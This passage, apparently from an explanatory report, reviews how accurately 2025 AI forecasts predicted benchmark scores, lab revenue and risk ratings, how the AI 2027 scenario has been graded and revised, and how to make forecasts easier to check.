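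| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

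These are good forecasts of capability, especially for mathematics and research tasks. Forecasters who answered after o3's announcement had an advantage, because o3 had already scored much higher on some tests.

Forecasters did much worse on revenue. The out-of-date starting value explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion in late 2024. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, which even from that base would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

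The forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner were no better at predicting 2025 than those who expected it later, so a good record over one year is weak evidence of who is right about when it will happen. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and, like the group's, far too low on revenue.

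The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. A standard way to grade such answers is the Brier score:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The median answers score about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. This is no evidence of forecasting skill, though three questions are too few to show that the group was bad at it.

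The largest error was about biology, where forecasters didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI cites a study in which biologists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, also drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

### What has happened to *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI progress in stages, ending in AI far beyond human ability by late 2027. For mid-2025, it predicted agents that could order a burrito but struggled to attract users. Coding agents would work more like employees but would still be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

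The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges these milestones broadly correct, and the evidence supports this. ChatGPT agent appeared on time and didn't become widely used, while Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September. But the predictions looked only a few months ahead, and OpenAI already had a similar agent, Operator. The group overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, which it expected to be three to nine months. It now puts the lead at two months at most.

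The numerical forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Overall, the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

That percentage depends on how the group calculates it. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. One forecast was also unclear because the published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in that graph, but 104% of the pace in the model the group had meant to show.

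In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. The group had by then dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the increase may partly reflect the change in questions. Its worst error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. It also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

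The group's dates for future milestones became later during 2025 and have since become earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), based on METR's study of Anthropic, that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development.

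This change relies heavily on one report, and Anthropic removed the report's most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who worked on the study, as wanting far more and better concrete evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50% and thinks many people are now making updates they should have made earlier. Naam argues that results from real work at OpenAI and Google are falling further behind the forecasts. A forecast that moves by more than a year within a few months should have had a wide margin of error.

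### How to make forecasts easier to check

A useful forecast of agents would name the task, the success rate, the price and the date. An example is "By December 31, 2024, a product that costs less than $50 a month will correctly book 80% of a fixed set of 100 trips." The forecast "agents will plan trips" is too vague to be proved wrong. A forecast should also include a probability, so that a forecaster who says 60% gets a different grade from one who says 95%.

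A forecast's deadline matters because a prediction that comes true years late could otherwise be counted as correct. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The report defends such grades on the ground that a prediction is only a forecast if it can be proved wrong by a set date.

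Forecasters should also choose the grading method beforehand and keep the original questions even if they later add better ones. A forecast can make a good general impression and still get details wrong, as *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows. A June 2026 scorecard of the same name finds that coding agents had become strong, as the essay expected, but marks its claim that open models would fall behind as wrong. The scorecard gives no credit for the essay's revenue forecast, because actual revenue was well behind it despite favourable headlines.

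The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven predictions, ten hits and one partial hit, but the full record has 33 hits out of 69, or 48%. The report's publisher makes the misses as easy to find as the hits, which is unusual. Most people who predicted something else for 2024 have no reason to mention it now, and looking up who foresaw the rise of video and agents adds to the bias because the search starts with two predictions that came true.
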